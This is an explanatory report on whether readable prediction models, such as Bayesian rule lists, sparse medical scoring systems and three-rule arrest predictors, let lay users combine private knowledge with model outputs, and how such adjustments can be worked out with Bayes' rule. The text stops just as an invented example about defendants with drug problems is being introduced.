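# Whether Explainable Machine-Learning Models Let Lay Users Combine Their Own Knowledge with Predictions

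## Prediction models, explanations and the people who use them

Hospitals, courts and lenders use statistical models to estimate how likely a patient is to get worse, a released prisoner to commit another crime, or a borrower to default. Usually a person still makes the final decision, using the estimate as one input, and that person often knows something about the case that the model leaves out. Researchers in interpretable machine learning study, among other things, whether people make better use of such knowledge when they can see how the model works.

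A patient arrives at an emergency department with bleeding from the gut. A nurse calculates the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 23 and rises with the risk that the patient will need urgent treatment or die. The score is 1, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Then the patient mentions taking blood thinners, which raise the risk of severe bleeding. The score does not include these drugs, and *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) points out that the patient's electronic record may not list them either. Should the nurse raise the risk estimate, and by how much? Does it help to know how the score came to 1?

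Private information is anything with predictive value that the user knows but the model does not take into account. Alur and colleagues looked for signs of it in the records of 3,617 patients with gut bleeding. They paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the score, then swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair, so that a patient who went home counted as hospitalised and vice versa. If the physicians had used nothing beyond the nine inputs, the swaps should have removed errors about as often as they added them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse, 2 made them better and the rest changed nothing. The physicians were therefore using something outside the score, though the data are not enough to identify it. The same group raises one obvious possibility in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), which is that a physician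 can examine the patient, while any algorithm that works from the record must give two patients with identical records the same score.

People can have private information that they can't state as a specific fact. The review *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* found that nurses often describe feeling worried about a patient before the vital signs change, although all of its evidence was retrospective. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses at the Mayo Clinic record their worry on a five-point scale over some 31,000 patient-shifts, and found that their scores predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

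People may know that a fact matters without knowing how far to adjust a prediction for it. Some Danish hospitals leave that decision to nurses. Their standard early warning score turns a patient's vital signs into a total from 0 to 20, and a version designed in 2018 lets a nurse subtract up to 4 points or add up to 6 on clinical judgement. Langkjaer, Bundgaard and colleagues (2022) report in *How nurses use National Early Warning Score and Individual Early Warning Score* that the rules for these adjustments differed from ward to ward. In the focus groups for *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, nurses discussing the change raised the fear of making mistakes. Letting nurses adjust the score is evidently not enough to ensure that they adjust it well. In a trial with 90,964 patients, which Langkjaer and colleagues summarise, the adjustable score did as well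 as the fixed one on deaths within 30 days, but deaths among surgical patients went up.

### Models, black boxes and explanations

A prediction model uses facts about a case to make a prediction. Each kind of fact is called a feature. The bleeding score uses nine features: urea and haemoglobin in the blood, blood pressure, pulse, heart failure, liver disease, black stools, fainting and sex. In machine learning, a computer program builds the model from training data, a large collection of past cases with known outcomes. The program searches for a rule that fits those outcomes, and the finished model applies the rule to new cases.

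A rule learned from data captures correlations but not the reasons for them. Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), gives the example of a training set in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The resulting model may label every orange object a basketball, and it will score well as long as the test pictures come from the same source. A person who knows what a basketball is would notice the error if the model gave that label to a piece of fruit.

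A black box is a model whose workings are hidden from its user. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to follow from those that are secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of a new arrest, is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it.

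An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can see how it reaches a prediction. Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that consists of three rules, which a learning algorithm found in records from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates on the Broward County data are similar to those of COMPAS.

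A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is a separate account, produced afterwards, of why a black box gave a certain output. It may be a ranking of the most influential features, a text with the influential words highlighted, or a few similar past cases. Because the account is separate, it can be wrong about the model. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts arrests from age and criminal record without using race. Since age and record correlate with race in the data, an explanation that cited race could match most of the black box's predictions and still misdescribe how it made them. The three-rule list avoids this problem because the rules that explain a prediction are the ones that produce it.

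Lipton's strictest standard for whether a person can "read" a model is simulatability, which means that a person can take the features of a case and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. The bleeding score easily meets this standard because a nurse can add it up by hand. Lipton admits that what counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but human patience and memory are limited enough to keep people from disagreeing widely about it.

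A model's size therefore matters as much as its type. Lipton argues that a deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) or an unwieldy rule list can be harder to follow than a small neural network, and so rejects the common view that trees and rule lists are interpretable as a class, in contrast to neural networks. The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning* gives the extreme example of a tree with a billion nodes. Lipton also notes that a large tree may be easy to use on a single case, because the path from the first question to the answer is short even when the tree is enormous. Someone who follows that path learns how the tree reached its prediction for one patient, but very little about how it would reach its prediction for the next.

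Simulatability concerns only the model. A clerk with no medical training could add up the points for urea without knowing that digested blood raises it. The clerk would understand the score completely but know little about the bleeding, for lack of task knowledge, which is knowledge of how the features of a case bear on the true answer, as distinct from how the model uses them.

### Two senses of "lay"

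Writing on explanations often uses "lay users" and "end users" for very different people. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that a doctor, a patient and a hospital assistant may all count as end users of the same medical tool. They propose recording what people know about machine learning separately from what they know about the domain the data come from. In this report, a lay user is someone who uses predictions but has no training in machine learning. Most doctors and judges are lay users in this sense, though they are experts at their task. Many participants in experiments are crowdworkers, people paid to do small online jobs, who usually have no training in machine learning and often none in the task either.

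Lay users are often novices, but not always, because being a novice depends on the task. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) deliberately gave crowdworkers tasks that need little expertise, such as deciding whether a beer review is favourable, which anyone who reads English fluently can do well. The same crowdworkers may be very poor at spotting fake hotel reviews. In an earlier experiment that Bansal and colleagues cite, unaided participants got 51.1% right, about the same as random guessing.

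The dispute over readable models is about this second sense. People can follow three rules or add up nine items without knowing any machine learning, so a simple enough model removes that obstacle, but it does not remove ignorance of the task. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) give examples of intuitions a user might bring, such as where the prostate lies and that dark areas in a scan suggest a tumour, or that older people tend not to reoffend. They add that such intuitions can be wrong.

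Private information and task knowledge may also belong to different people. The patient in the emergency department knows about the blood thinners but perhaps not how they affect a bleed. The nurse knows how they affect it but learns that the patient takes them only by talking to the patient. A patient given the full scoring sheet can see that blood thinners are not on it, but cannot tell from the sheet whether that omission matters or whether it is worth one point or six. An experiment that finds doctors adjusting well therefore cannot establish what a novice would do with the same sheet, and a failure among crowdworkers is weak evidence about doctors.

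### What counts as an improvement

People who do better with a decision aid than without it may only be copying it. If the model is more accurate than they are, copying it will improve their results even if they understand and contribute nothing. In the fake-review experiment, the model's help raised participants' accuracy from 51.1% to 74.6%, but the model alone scored 87.0%. Bansal and colleagues collected a series of such studies, on tasks from income prediction to house prices, and in nearly all of them the best policy would have been to use the model alone.

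Hence the stricter standard of complementary performance: a person and a model together doing better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as a condition on errors. If $L$ is the average error over a set of cases, then

$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\, L_{\text{model}}).$$

Copying the model can never meet this standard, because it yields exactly $L_{\text{model}}$. The person has to catch some of the model's errors or bring in private information. This makes it the natural standard for the nurse's case, where a nurse reviews the score because the nurse has knowledge that the score doesn't reflect.

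A person and a model that both perform badly can meet the standard by performing slightly better together, as Ferrario and colleagues observe. Nobody can compute it until the true outcomes are known, so the nurse cannot use it to decide what to do tonight. It is also not always the right requirement, because where law or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, improving on the unaided person's performance is worthwhile in itself.

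People working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI help outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, used AI agents to read 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern, with a gain of 0.53 and a shortfall of 0.35. It excluded simple predictive models, so it bears on risk scores only by analogy. It also found larger gains over unaided people where the AI provided explanations. This could be because the explanations helped people think, or only because they made people more willing to follow a system that performed better than they did.

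The averages hide a difference between tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people from the same pool used the same interface on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair 69%, worse than the AI by itself. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair 90%, better than either. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI. This explanation is unproven, but the pattern holds across all the studies they collected. On average, teams did better than either partner alone when the person was stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

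In many of these experiments, the person and the model are given the same input, such as a review or photograph, so the person has no private information to add and can contribute only by judging better. Some experiments also allow only a choice between two labels, so the person's final answer must either agree with the model or contradict it. This leaves out partial adjustments, such as a nurse raising a predicted risk from 5% to 12%.

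### The two positions

Rudin and others who favour interpretable models argue that users who can read a model can see which facts it leaves out and how it weighs the rest, so they can judge how much a missing fact should change the estimate. They say this adjustment is very hard to make with a black-box model.

Chen and colleagues formalize the opposing view that seeing how a model works can teach people about the model, but cannot improve their understanding of the right answer, or of where the model errs, unless they already know something about the task. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps decision-makers only to the extent that it lets them verify that the proposed answer is correct.

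## How Bayesian rule lists and sparse scoring systems reach a prediction

When researchers say that a user could read a model and correct it, they usually mean a rule list or a scoring system. With a rule list, the user works down a series of if-then statements and stops at the first one that fits the case. With a scoring system, the user adds up points. Anyone can do either by hand, but finding a good rule list or scoring system in the data is much harder. The way a program finds it affects what a reader can safely conclude from it.

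### Building a Bayesian rule list

In *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) set out to predict strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes strokes more likely. They had insurance records for 12,586 patients, 1,786 of whom had a stroke within a year of diagnosis. For each patient, they noted age, sex, and the presence or absence of 4,146 drugs and conditions.

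A program first searches the records for candidates for the "if" part of a rule, such as "has diabetes" or "has diabetes and is over 60". It keeps every candidate that has no more than two conditions and is common enough (the threshold in the stroke study was 10%). This left about 2,200 candidates in that study, and the program then had to pick a few and put them in order.

The method is Bayesian, which means that it starts with a probability for every possible list and then updates those probabilities using the data. The starting probability, or prior, favours short lists made of short rules. For a list $d$ with $m$ rules, where rule $j$ has the "if" part $a_j$ with $c_j$ conditions, it is

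$$p(d) = p(m)\prod_{j=1}^{m} p(c_j)\,p(a_j).$$

The first factor depends only on the length of the list and is proportional to $\lambda^m/m!$, where $\lambda$ is the length the researcher expects. Letham and colleagues set it to 3, which makes the length factor for three rules about four times that for six and about four thousand times that for twelve. The second factor has the same form and favours rules with about one condition. The third divides the probability evenly among all the unused candidates of the same size. Every added rule therefore makes any particular list much less probable at the start, and a longer list must fit the data better to make up for this.

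The likelihood measures that fit. Each patient belongs to the first rule that applies to them, so a list sorts the patients into groups. If group $j$ contains $S_j$ patients who had a stroke and $H_j$ who did not, then with the settings used in the study the likelihood is proportional to

$$\prod_{j} \frac{S_j!\;H_j!}{(S_j+H_j+1)!}.$$

The product includes a fraction for the patients left over at the end, to whom no rule applies. Each fraction is larger when nearly everyone in the group had the same outcome. It is 1/11 for a group of ten patients with no strokes and 1/2,772 for a group of ten with five strokes. Good lists therefore sort patients into groups where most had strokes and groups where most did not.

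Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives each list's updated probability, up to a constant. There are far too many lists to check them all, so the program samples them. It starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes moving, adding or removing one rule. It tends to accept changes that make the list more probable, but sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable so that it doesn't get stuck. Letham and colleagues ran this process from three random starting points, discarded the first half of each run and checked that the runs agreed. The process usually took 50,000 steps.

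Sampling produces thousands of lists, but a user needs only one. Letham and colleagues calculate the average length and average rule size of the sampled lists, then pick the most probable list that roughly matches both. They don't use the most probable list overall because the prior can make it much shorter than the typical sampled list.

Finally, the model estimates a stroke risk for each rule. If $S$ of the $N$ patients in a rule had strokes, the estimate is $(S+1)/(N+2)$, which is close to the proportion $S/N$ but slightly nearer to one half. The same counts give a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the group's true rate with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. For example, with 83 strokes among 351 patients, the estimated risk is 84/353, or 23.8%, and the interval is about 19% to 28%.

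### One patient, and a trap

The program produced this list from one of the five training sets in the study:

| Order | If the patient has... | Stroke risk within a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | paralysis of one side of the body, and is over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| 2 | a cerebrovascular disorder (indicating an earlier stroke) | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| 3 | had a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
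| 4 | a narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
| 5 | altered consciousness, and is over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| 6 | an age of 70 or less | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| 7 | none of the above | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

For a 68-year-old man with high blood pressure who once had a mini-stroke and has none of the other conditions in the list, the third rule is the first that applies. His predicted risk is therefore 23.8%, and the later rules aren't used.

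He is also under 70, and someone who skimmed the list might think the 4.6% on the sixth line was his risk. That figure is the rate among people of 70 or under to whom none of the first five rules applies, so it leaves out everyone who has had a mini-stroke. The rate for all people of 70 or under must be higher, because the program had already removed many of the sickest before it calculated the 4.6%. His age is also no basis for lowering the 23.8%, because the list has no figure for how age affects the risk of someone who has had a mini-stroke.

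The same mistake is easier to see in a short rule list that Letham and colleagues built from Titanic passenger records. The first rule gives adult men a 21% chance of survival, and the second gives third-class passengers 44%. Because the first rule already covers adult men, the 44% applies only to women and children in third class. Someone who quoted it as the survival rate for all of third class would leave out the adult men, who were the most likely to die.

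So every line below the first applies only if none of the earlier rules does, which gives the seventh line of the stroke list six unwritten conditions. Each rule is short, but these conditions add up down the list, and the words "else if" are the only reminder of them. The risks don't have to decrease down the list either, and the fifth is slightly higher than the fourth. Letham and colleagues mention a later variant, the falling rule list, which forces the risks to decrease from top to bottom.

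### How accurate the stroke list is

Doctors already had a simple tool for this prediction, called CHADS2. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A panel of experts chose the items and the points. The 68-year-old scores 3, which corresponds to a risk of 5.9%, about a quarter of the rule list's estimate.

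Much of that gap probably reflects differences between the patient populations rather than the use of rules or points. *An Interpretable Stroke Prediction Model using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, an earlier version of the work, notes that the CHADS2 risks came from 1,733 Medicare patients, of whom 94 had strokes over about a year. That rate is 5%, compared with 14% in the records used to build the rule list. A printed risk describes the population that supplied the data, so a user who applies it to a different population may be badly wrong even after adding up the points correctly. The risks for the highest CHADS2 scores are also unreliable, because only five patients in that study scored 6.

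It is fairer to compare the methods by how well they rank patients than by the printed percentages. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Letham and colleagues trained each machine-learning method on four fifths of the patients and tested it on the remaining fifth. They did this five times, and repeated the procedure for men and women separately.

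| Method | AUC, all patients | AUC, men only |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all sampled rule lists | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.739 |
| The single rule list | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 | 0.753 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 | 0.730 |
| CART decision tree | 0.704 | 0.581 |
| C5.0 decision tree | 0.704 | 0.539 |
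| CHA2DS2-VASc (CHADS2 with three more items) | 0.677 | 0.701 |

The rule list clearly outperforms CHADS2 overall, but among men its lead is less than 0.01, well within the variation from one test to the next. The list also had an advantage because it was trained on the same database that supplied the test patients, while CHADS2 was developed on other data.

The top line of the table shows that making the model readable reduced its predictive performance. Averaging over all the sampled lists matched the random forest, but nobody can read thousands of lists at once, and Letham and colleagues say the averaged version is no longer interpretable. Picking one list that a doctor could use lowered the AUC by about 0.02 overall and by 0.04 among men, which may be an acceptable loss.

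CHA2DS2-VASc did worse than the shorter score it was supposed to improve. In its calibration study, stroke risk was 9.6% for patients who scored 7 but 6.7% for patients who scored 8, although a higher score is supposed to mean a higher risk. Letham and colleagues take this as a sign that experts find it hard to build simple models by hand.

### Learning a scoring system from data

Many medical scores began as a committee's best guess or as a statistical model with its numbers rounded off. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, proposed letting a program search directly for the best set of small whole-number points. Their method, SLIM, looks for the points $\lambda$ that minimise

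$$\frac{\text{number of wrong predictions}}{N} + C_0 \times (\text{number of items with non-zero points}),$$

where $N$ is the number of training cases and the points must be whole numbers in a range such as −10 to 10. (A tiny extra term makes the program prefer 1 and 1 to 2 and 2 when both give the same predictions.)

The constant $C_0$ is the most accuracy that the program will give up to remove one item. If $C_0$ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 training cases, an item stays on the sheet only if dropping it would cause at least ten more errors. A higher $C_0$ gives a shorter sheet. An item missing from the sheet may still matter a good deal, because its absence means that it didn't reduce errors by enough, given the items already there.

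SLIM gives a yes-or-no answer. Doctors often want a risk instead, and in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), Ustun and Rudin replaced the count of errors with a measure called logistic loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happened. The resulting models turn a total score $s$ (including a fixed starting value) into a risk using

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

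Each additional point multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

Searching for whole numbers directly can give more accurate risk estimates than fitting a model and then rounding it. Ustun and Rudin compared the two approaches on census data about who earns over $50,000, using models with at most five items. Ordinary rounding left an average gap of 10.5 percentage points between predicted and actual rates, while their method reduced it to 2.6. Rounding can also remove small effects. On data about a bank's marketing calls, it removed every item, so the model gave everyone the same risk.

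### Working a seizure score by hand

The 2HELPS2B score came out of this method. It estimates the risk of seizures in hospital patients whose brain activity doctors are recording with an electroencephalogram (EEG). The program learned it from 5,427 recordings. One point goes to each of the following:

- a repeating pattern faster than two per second
- isolated epilepsy-like discharges
- any of three specific patterns that tend to precede seizures
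- fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of those patterns
- an earlier seizure

Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges get two points. The starting value is −3, so the formula becomes $1/(1+e^{3-\text{points}})$.

Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, the EEG shows isolated discharges, and no other item on the score sheet applies. The total is 2 points, and the risk is $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27%. An hour later the recording shows brief rhythmic bursts, which add 2 points. The total is now 4, and the risk is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%.

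Those bursts added 46 percentage points to the first patient's risk. For a patient who started with 0 points, the same bursts would raise the risk from 5% to 27%, an increase of 22 percentage points. A reader who concluded from the first patient that bursts always add 46 percentage points would be wrong. Two points on the score always multiply the odds by about 7.4, but few people think in odds without practice.

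Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Actual rate, original patients | 3% | 12% | 34% | 52% | 71% | 84% |
| Actual rate, new patients | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

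The predictions are very good for a sheet that fits on an index card. The one clear miss is at 2 points, where the actual rate was 34% in both groups. This is at least partly because the points are whole numbers. With this formula, the predicted risk can be 27% or 50% but nothing in between, so no choice of points could have produced 34%.

The score also seems accurate on shorter recordings. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, 2025) applied it to EEGs of 20 to 30 minutes at a hospital in Taiwan. Of the patients with 1 point, 12% had a seizure within 24 hours, exactly as predicted. All of the patients with 4 or more points did, but there were only five.

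### Three rules for predicting crime

Bayesian rule lists are found by sampling, which can miss a better list. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presented CORELS, a method that minimises the error rate plus a fixed penalty for each rule. CORELS also proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules would have a lower total on the training data.

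Checking every possible rule list is impractical. The Broward County arrest data gave about 122 candidate rules, which can form 1.8 million ordered lists of three and nearly 25 billion lists of five. CORELS builds lists from the top down and, for each partial list, calculates the lowest penalised error that any completed version could achieve. If that error is higher than that of the best complete list found so far, the program discards the partial list and every list that begins with it. On the data that Angelino and colleagues tried, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved that it was the best within about ten minutes.

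The three-rule list described earlier, which uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences, came from this method. On people left out of the training data, lists found this way were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, the secret commercial tool.

The claim that three rules can match COMPAS holds up, at least for overall accuracy in one Florida county. How impressive that is depends on how hard new charges are to predict. About 46% of the people in the data were charged again, so a program that always predicted "no" would be right 54% of the time. COMPAS and the three rules both improve on that by about 12 percentage points, and Angelino and colleagues found that random forests did no better. A few facts about age and criminal record may contain most of the predictive information in such files, which would leave little room for a more complicated model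 to improve accuracy.

### Whether readable models give up accuracy

Rudin, who co-developed all four of the methods above, has long argued that more accurate models of tabular data (the kind that fits in a spreadsheet with meaningful columns) usually don't have to be harder to read, though many people in machine learning assume they do. Letham and colleagues are more cautious, offering a working hypothesis that many real data sets permit surprisingly small models.

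Simple models probably predict about as well as black boxes on many data sets, but certainly not on all. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network with a readable structure and also reports how simpler methods did on seven data sets, using a measure from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common outcomes equal weight. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a popular black box made of many small trees, scored 0.716, a difference few users would notice. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224, a decision tree 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. A hospital that insisted on the simple model in that second case would get much worse predictions than the data could support.

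*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real data sets to see whether features of the data, such as its size and linearity, could predict which methods would do best. When the task was to predict a number, the same few methods tended to win, and the features predicted which. For yes-or-no predictions, such as those about strokes and arrests, there was no stable ranking and the features were little help. The study compared interpretable models only with one another, so it doesn't show how far they fall behind black boxes. But it suggests that the only way to find out whether a short list is good enough for a particular yes-or-no problem is to build one and test it.

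Other recent work closes the accuracy gap by making only part of the model readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) starts from a large neural network that can make predictions for a new table of data, and changes its last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. Across 55 data sets, the three versions averaged 82.8% to 82.9% accuracy, within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable network without that step. The user can see which past cases counted and by how much. But the weights come from comparing long strings of numbers inside the network, which nobody could do by hand, so the model is still a black box by Lipton's test of simulatability.

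This matters for the argument about lay users because the readable models that come closest to black boxes in accuracy overall are mostly not ones that a nurse could add up at a bedside. For the seven-line list and the six-item score, the accuracy comparisons above come largely from the methods' inventors, and Billa and colleagues warn that comparisons made to introduce a new method can unintentionally favour it. Still, the results for strokes, seizures and arrests are good enough to take the proposal seriously. In those cases at least, a user could use a model that fits on one sheet of paper and lose little or no accuracy.

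### What the sheet of paper leaves out

Someone reading the stroke list can find the one rule that produced a prediction and see which change in the facts would have led to a different one. The intervals also show how precise each risk estimate is. The interval for the mini-stroke rule, 19.5% to 28.4%, is about six times as wide as the one for people aged 70 or under, largely because the rule covers far fewer patients. It is an interval for the group's average rate, not for any one patient's risk, and the risks of people with mini-strokes in their records surely vary more widely than that.

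A scoring system shows the user how much each item counts, and each item counts the same for everybody. This makes the score easy to follow, but it is also an assumption. If an earlier seizure were especially dangerous in combination with a certain EEG pattern, a sum of separate points could not reflect that. The direction of each item may be an assumption too. 2HELPS2B's developers required the points to agree with what neurologists already believed, so if a doctor is reassured to find that earlier seizures raise the score, that reassurance rests partly on other neurologists' opinions.

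Missing items are harder to interpret. High blood pressure gets a point in CHADS2 but doesn't appear in the stroke list, although the program could choose from every diagnosis in the records. Other rules may have carried the same information, or the prior may have kept the list too short to include it. Letham and colleagues note that many different lists can be about equally accurate, so which facts appear also depends partly on chance. Struck and colleagues found no significant association between later seizures and sedation, coma or antiseizure drugs. A doctor who has only the score sheet can't tell whether a missing item was tested and found unhelpful, as these were, or never recorded.

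Even the outcome that a score predicts can be unclear. Ustun and Rudin describe the seizure risk as the chance of a seizure in the next 24 hours. Struck and colleagues tested the score against seizures at any time during monitoring, which lasted 48 hours for the typical patient. They also counted anything missing from a patient's record as absent, so a zero on the sheet could mean either that a doctor looked and found nothing or that nobody wrote anything down.

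The three arrest rules give a judge the least information because they come without probabilities. A man of 19 with no record and a man of 40 with twelve prior offences both get a "yes", and the judge can't tell from the list which is more likely to be charged again. Angelino and colleagues warn against using such models to set policy. The rules are not causal, and they don't account for whether it is worse to detain someone harmless or to release someone dangerous.

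## Why a readable model might let people add what they know

A judge who uses the three arrest rules will usually know a good deal more about the defendant than age, sex and number of prior offences. Rudin thinks people making high-stakes decisions often have such extra information. If the circumstances of a crime were much worse than the charge suggests, the judge may want to raise the estimated risk. Rudin argues that with a black box it is very hard to work out by how much, and lists this difficulty as the fourth of five objections to such models.

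The argument has four steps:

1. The user has private information about the case.
2. A readable model lets the user see that the prediction leaves this information out.
3. Seeing this lets the user judge how far to move the prediction.
4. The adjusted prediction is better than the original one.

Rudin states the first two explicitly. She only implies the third, by complaining that black boxes make the adjustment difficult. The fourth is the reason for wanting to adjust at all.

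### What COMPAS leaves out

Rudin's example is COMPAS, whose score does not depend on how serious the current crime is. Judges are instructed to combine the score with the crime's seriousness themselves, but Rudin thinks many of them may not know that the score omits it. This is a plausible guess, not a survey finding. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a man in the Florida records who faced a kidnapping charge, had no prior crimes and received a score of 1, the lowest on a scale of 1 to 10. A judge who took that score as an assessment of the whole case would be badly misled.

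COMPAS produces several scores, and not all of them leave out the current charge. Rudin, Wang and Coker wrote about the scores for general and violent reoffending. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), one of the eight items in a separate scale for pretrial release is the category of the most serious current offence. A judge who had heard that COMPAS leaves out the current charge and adjusted a pretrial score for it would count the charge twice. So users need to know what their score covers, as the second step assumes.

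The example is less helpful for the third step, because the seriousness of a crime can affect a judge's decision without changing the estimated risk of reoffending. A judge may detain someone at a lower risk because a repeat of the crime would do more harm. Rudin's argument is about adjusting the risk estimate itself, and a serious charge does not obviously raise the chance of a new arrest.

The company's planned successor to the pretrial scale is a plain sum of seven items. According to Stanford Law School's list, one item is whether the top charge is a felony property or fraud offence, and none is about violence. So a fraud charge apparently raises the score, but a kidnapping charge doesn't. Presumably the designers found that people accused of property crimes were more likely to miss court or get arrested again, though their reasons aren't in the factsheet. Because the score is so easy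 to read, a judge may notice that kidnapping adds no points and add some because it is a worse crime, which may make the estimate less accurate.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl made an older form of the argument in a 1954 book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. In his example, a formula uses facts such as age and academic field to give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. The family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have turned up in the sample, but anyone can see that a broken leg makes the trip much less likely and that the 90% estimate should be lowered.

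This case strongly favours human adjustment. A broken leg is so decisive that nobody needs to work out the exact size of the correction, or to read the formula, as long as they are fairly sure it doesn't include broken legs. Most private information is harder to use. A nurse who learns that a patient takes blood thinners doesn't know how much that matters, and the score may already reflect some of the effect through other items.

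Meehl did not think the broken-leg case justified overriding formulas in general. By 1954, about 20 studies had compared formulas with clinicians' judgment, and the formula did at least as well in every one. Meehl and two co-authors later warned that people too often think they have found a broken leg, since clinicians who were free to overrule a formula made more wrong corrections than right ones. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a 2005 review, states that Meehl's conclusion in favour of formulas "has stood up extremely well".

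That warning applies to the fourth step. Some private facts may justify a large adjustment, but people who are allowed to adjust predictions may still make them worse on average, because they also adjust for facts that justify little or no change.

Some of Meehl's contemporaries rejected the starting number itself. Gordon Allport, another psychologist, argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport had a point, because 80% is the right figure only when nothing else relevant is known about the person. Other relevant facts should change that figure, and probability theory gives an exact rule for how much.

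### How far to move the number

The rule is simplest in odds. Let $x$ stand for the features that the model uses and $z$ for the new fact. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x,z)}{P(\text{no}\mid x,z)}=\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid x)}{P(\text{no}\mid x)}\times\frac{P(z\mid \text{yes},x)}{P(z\mid \text{no},x)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the model's odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the new fact is if the outcome will occur than if it will not. The user multiplies the two.

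Suppose the model gives a defendant a 20% risk of arrest, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The judge learns something that is three times as common among people who go on to be arrested as among those who don't. That triples the odds to 0.75, which is a risk of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 defendants with a 20% risk, 200 will be arrested and 800 will not. If the new fact is true of 60% of those who will be arrested and 20% of those who won't, it is true of 120 people in the first group and 160 in the second. The defendant is one of these 280 people, of whom 120, or 43%, will be arrested.

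The professor's 90% chance of going to the cinema is equivalent to odds of 9. If broken legs are a hundred times rarer among people who go to the cinema than among people who stay at home, the odds fall to 0.09 and the probability to 8%. If they are a thousand times rarer, the probability falls to 0.9%. The professor will probably stay at home in both cases, so a guess at the ratio can be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the prediction. For the defendant, a ratio of 3 gives a probability of 43% and a ratio of 1.2 gives 23%, a difference that could easily decide whether a judge grants bail.

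The ratio has to come from people with the same features, which is why $x$ appears in both parts of the second fraction. This condition is easy to overlook, and it causes most of the trouble for the third step. Take a model that uses only one feature, whether a person has more than three prior arrests, and suppose the judge learns that the defendant has a drug problem. These invented figures describe 4,300 people:

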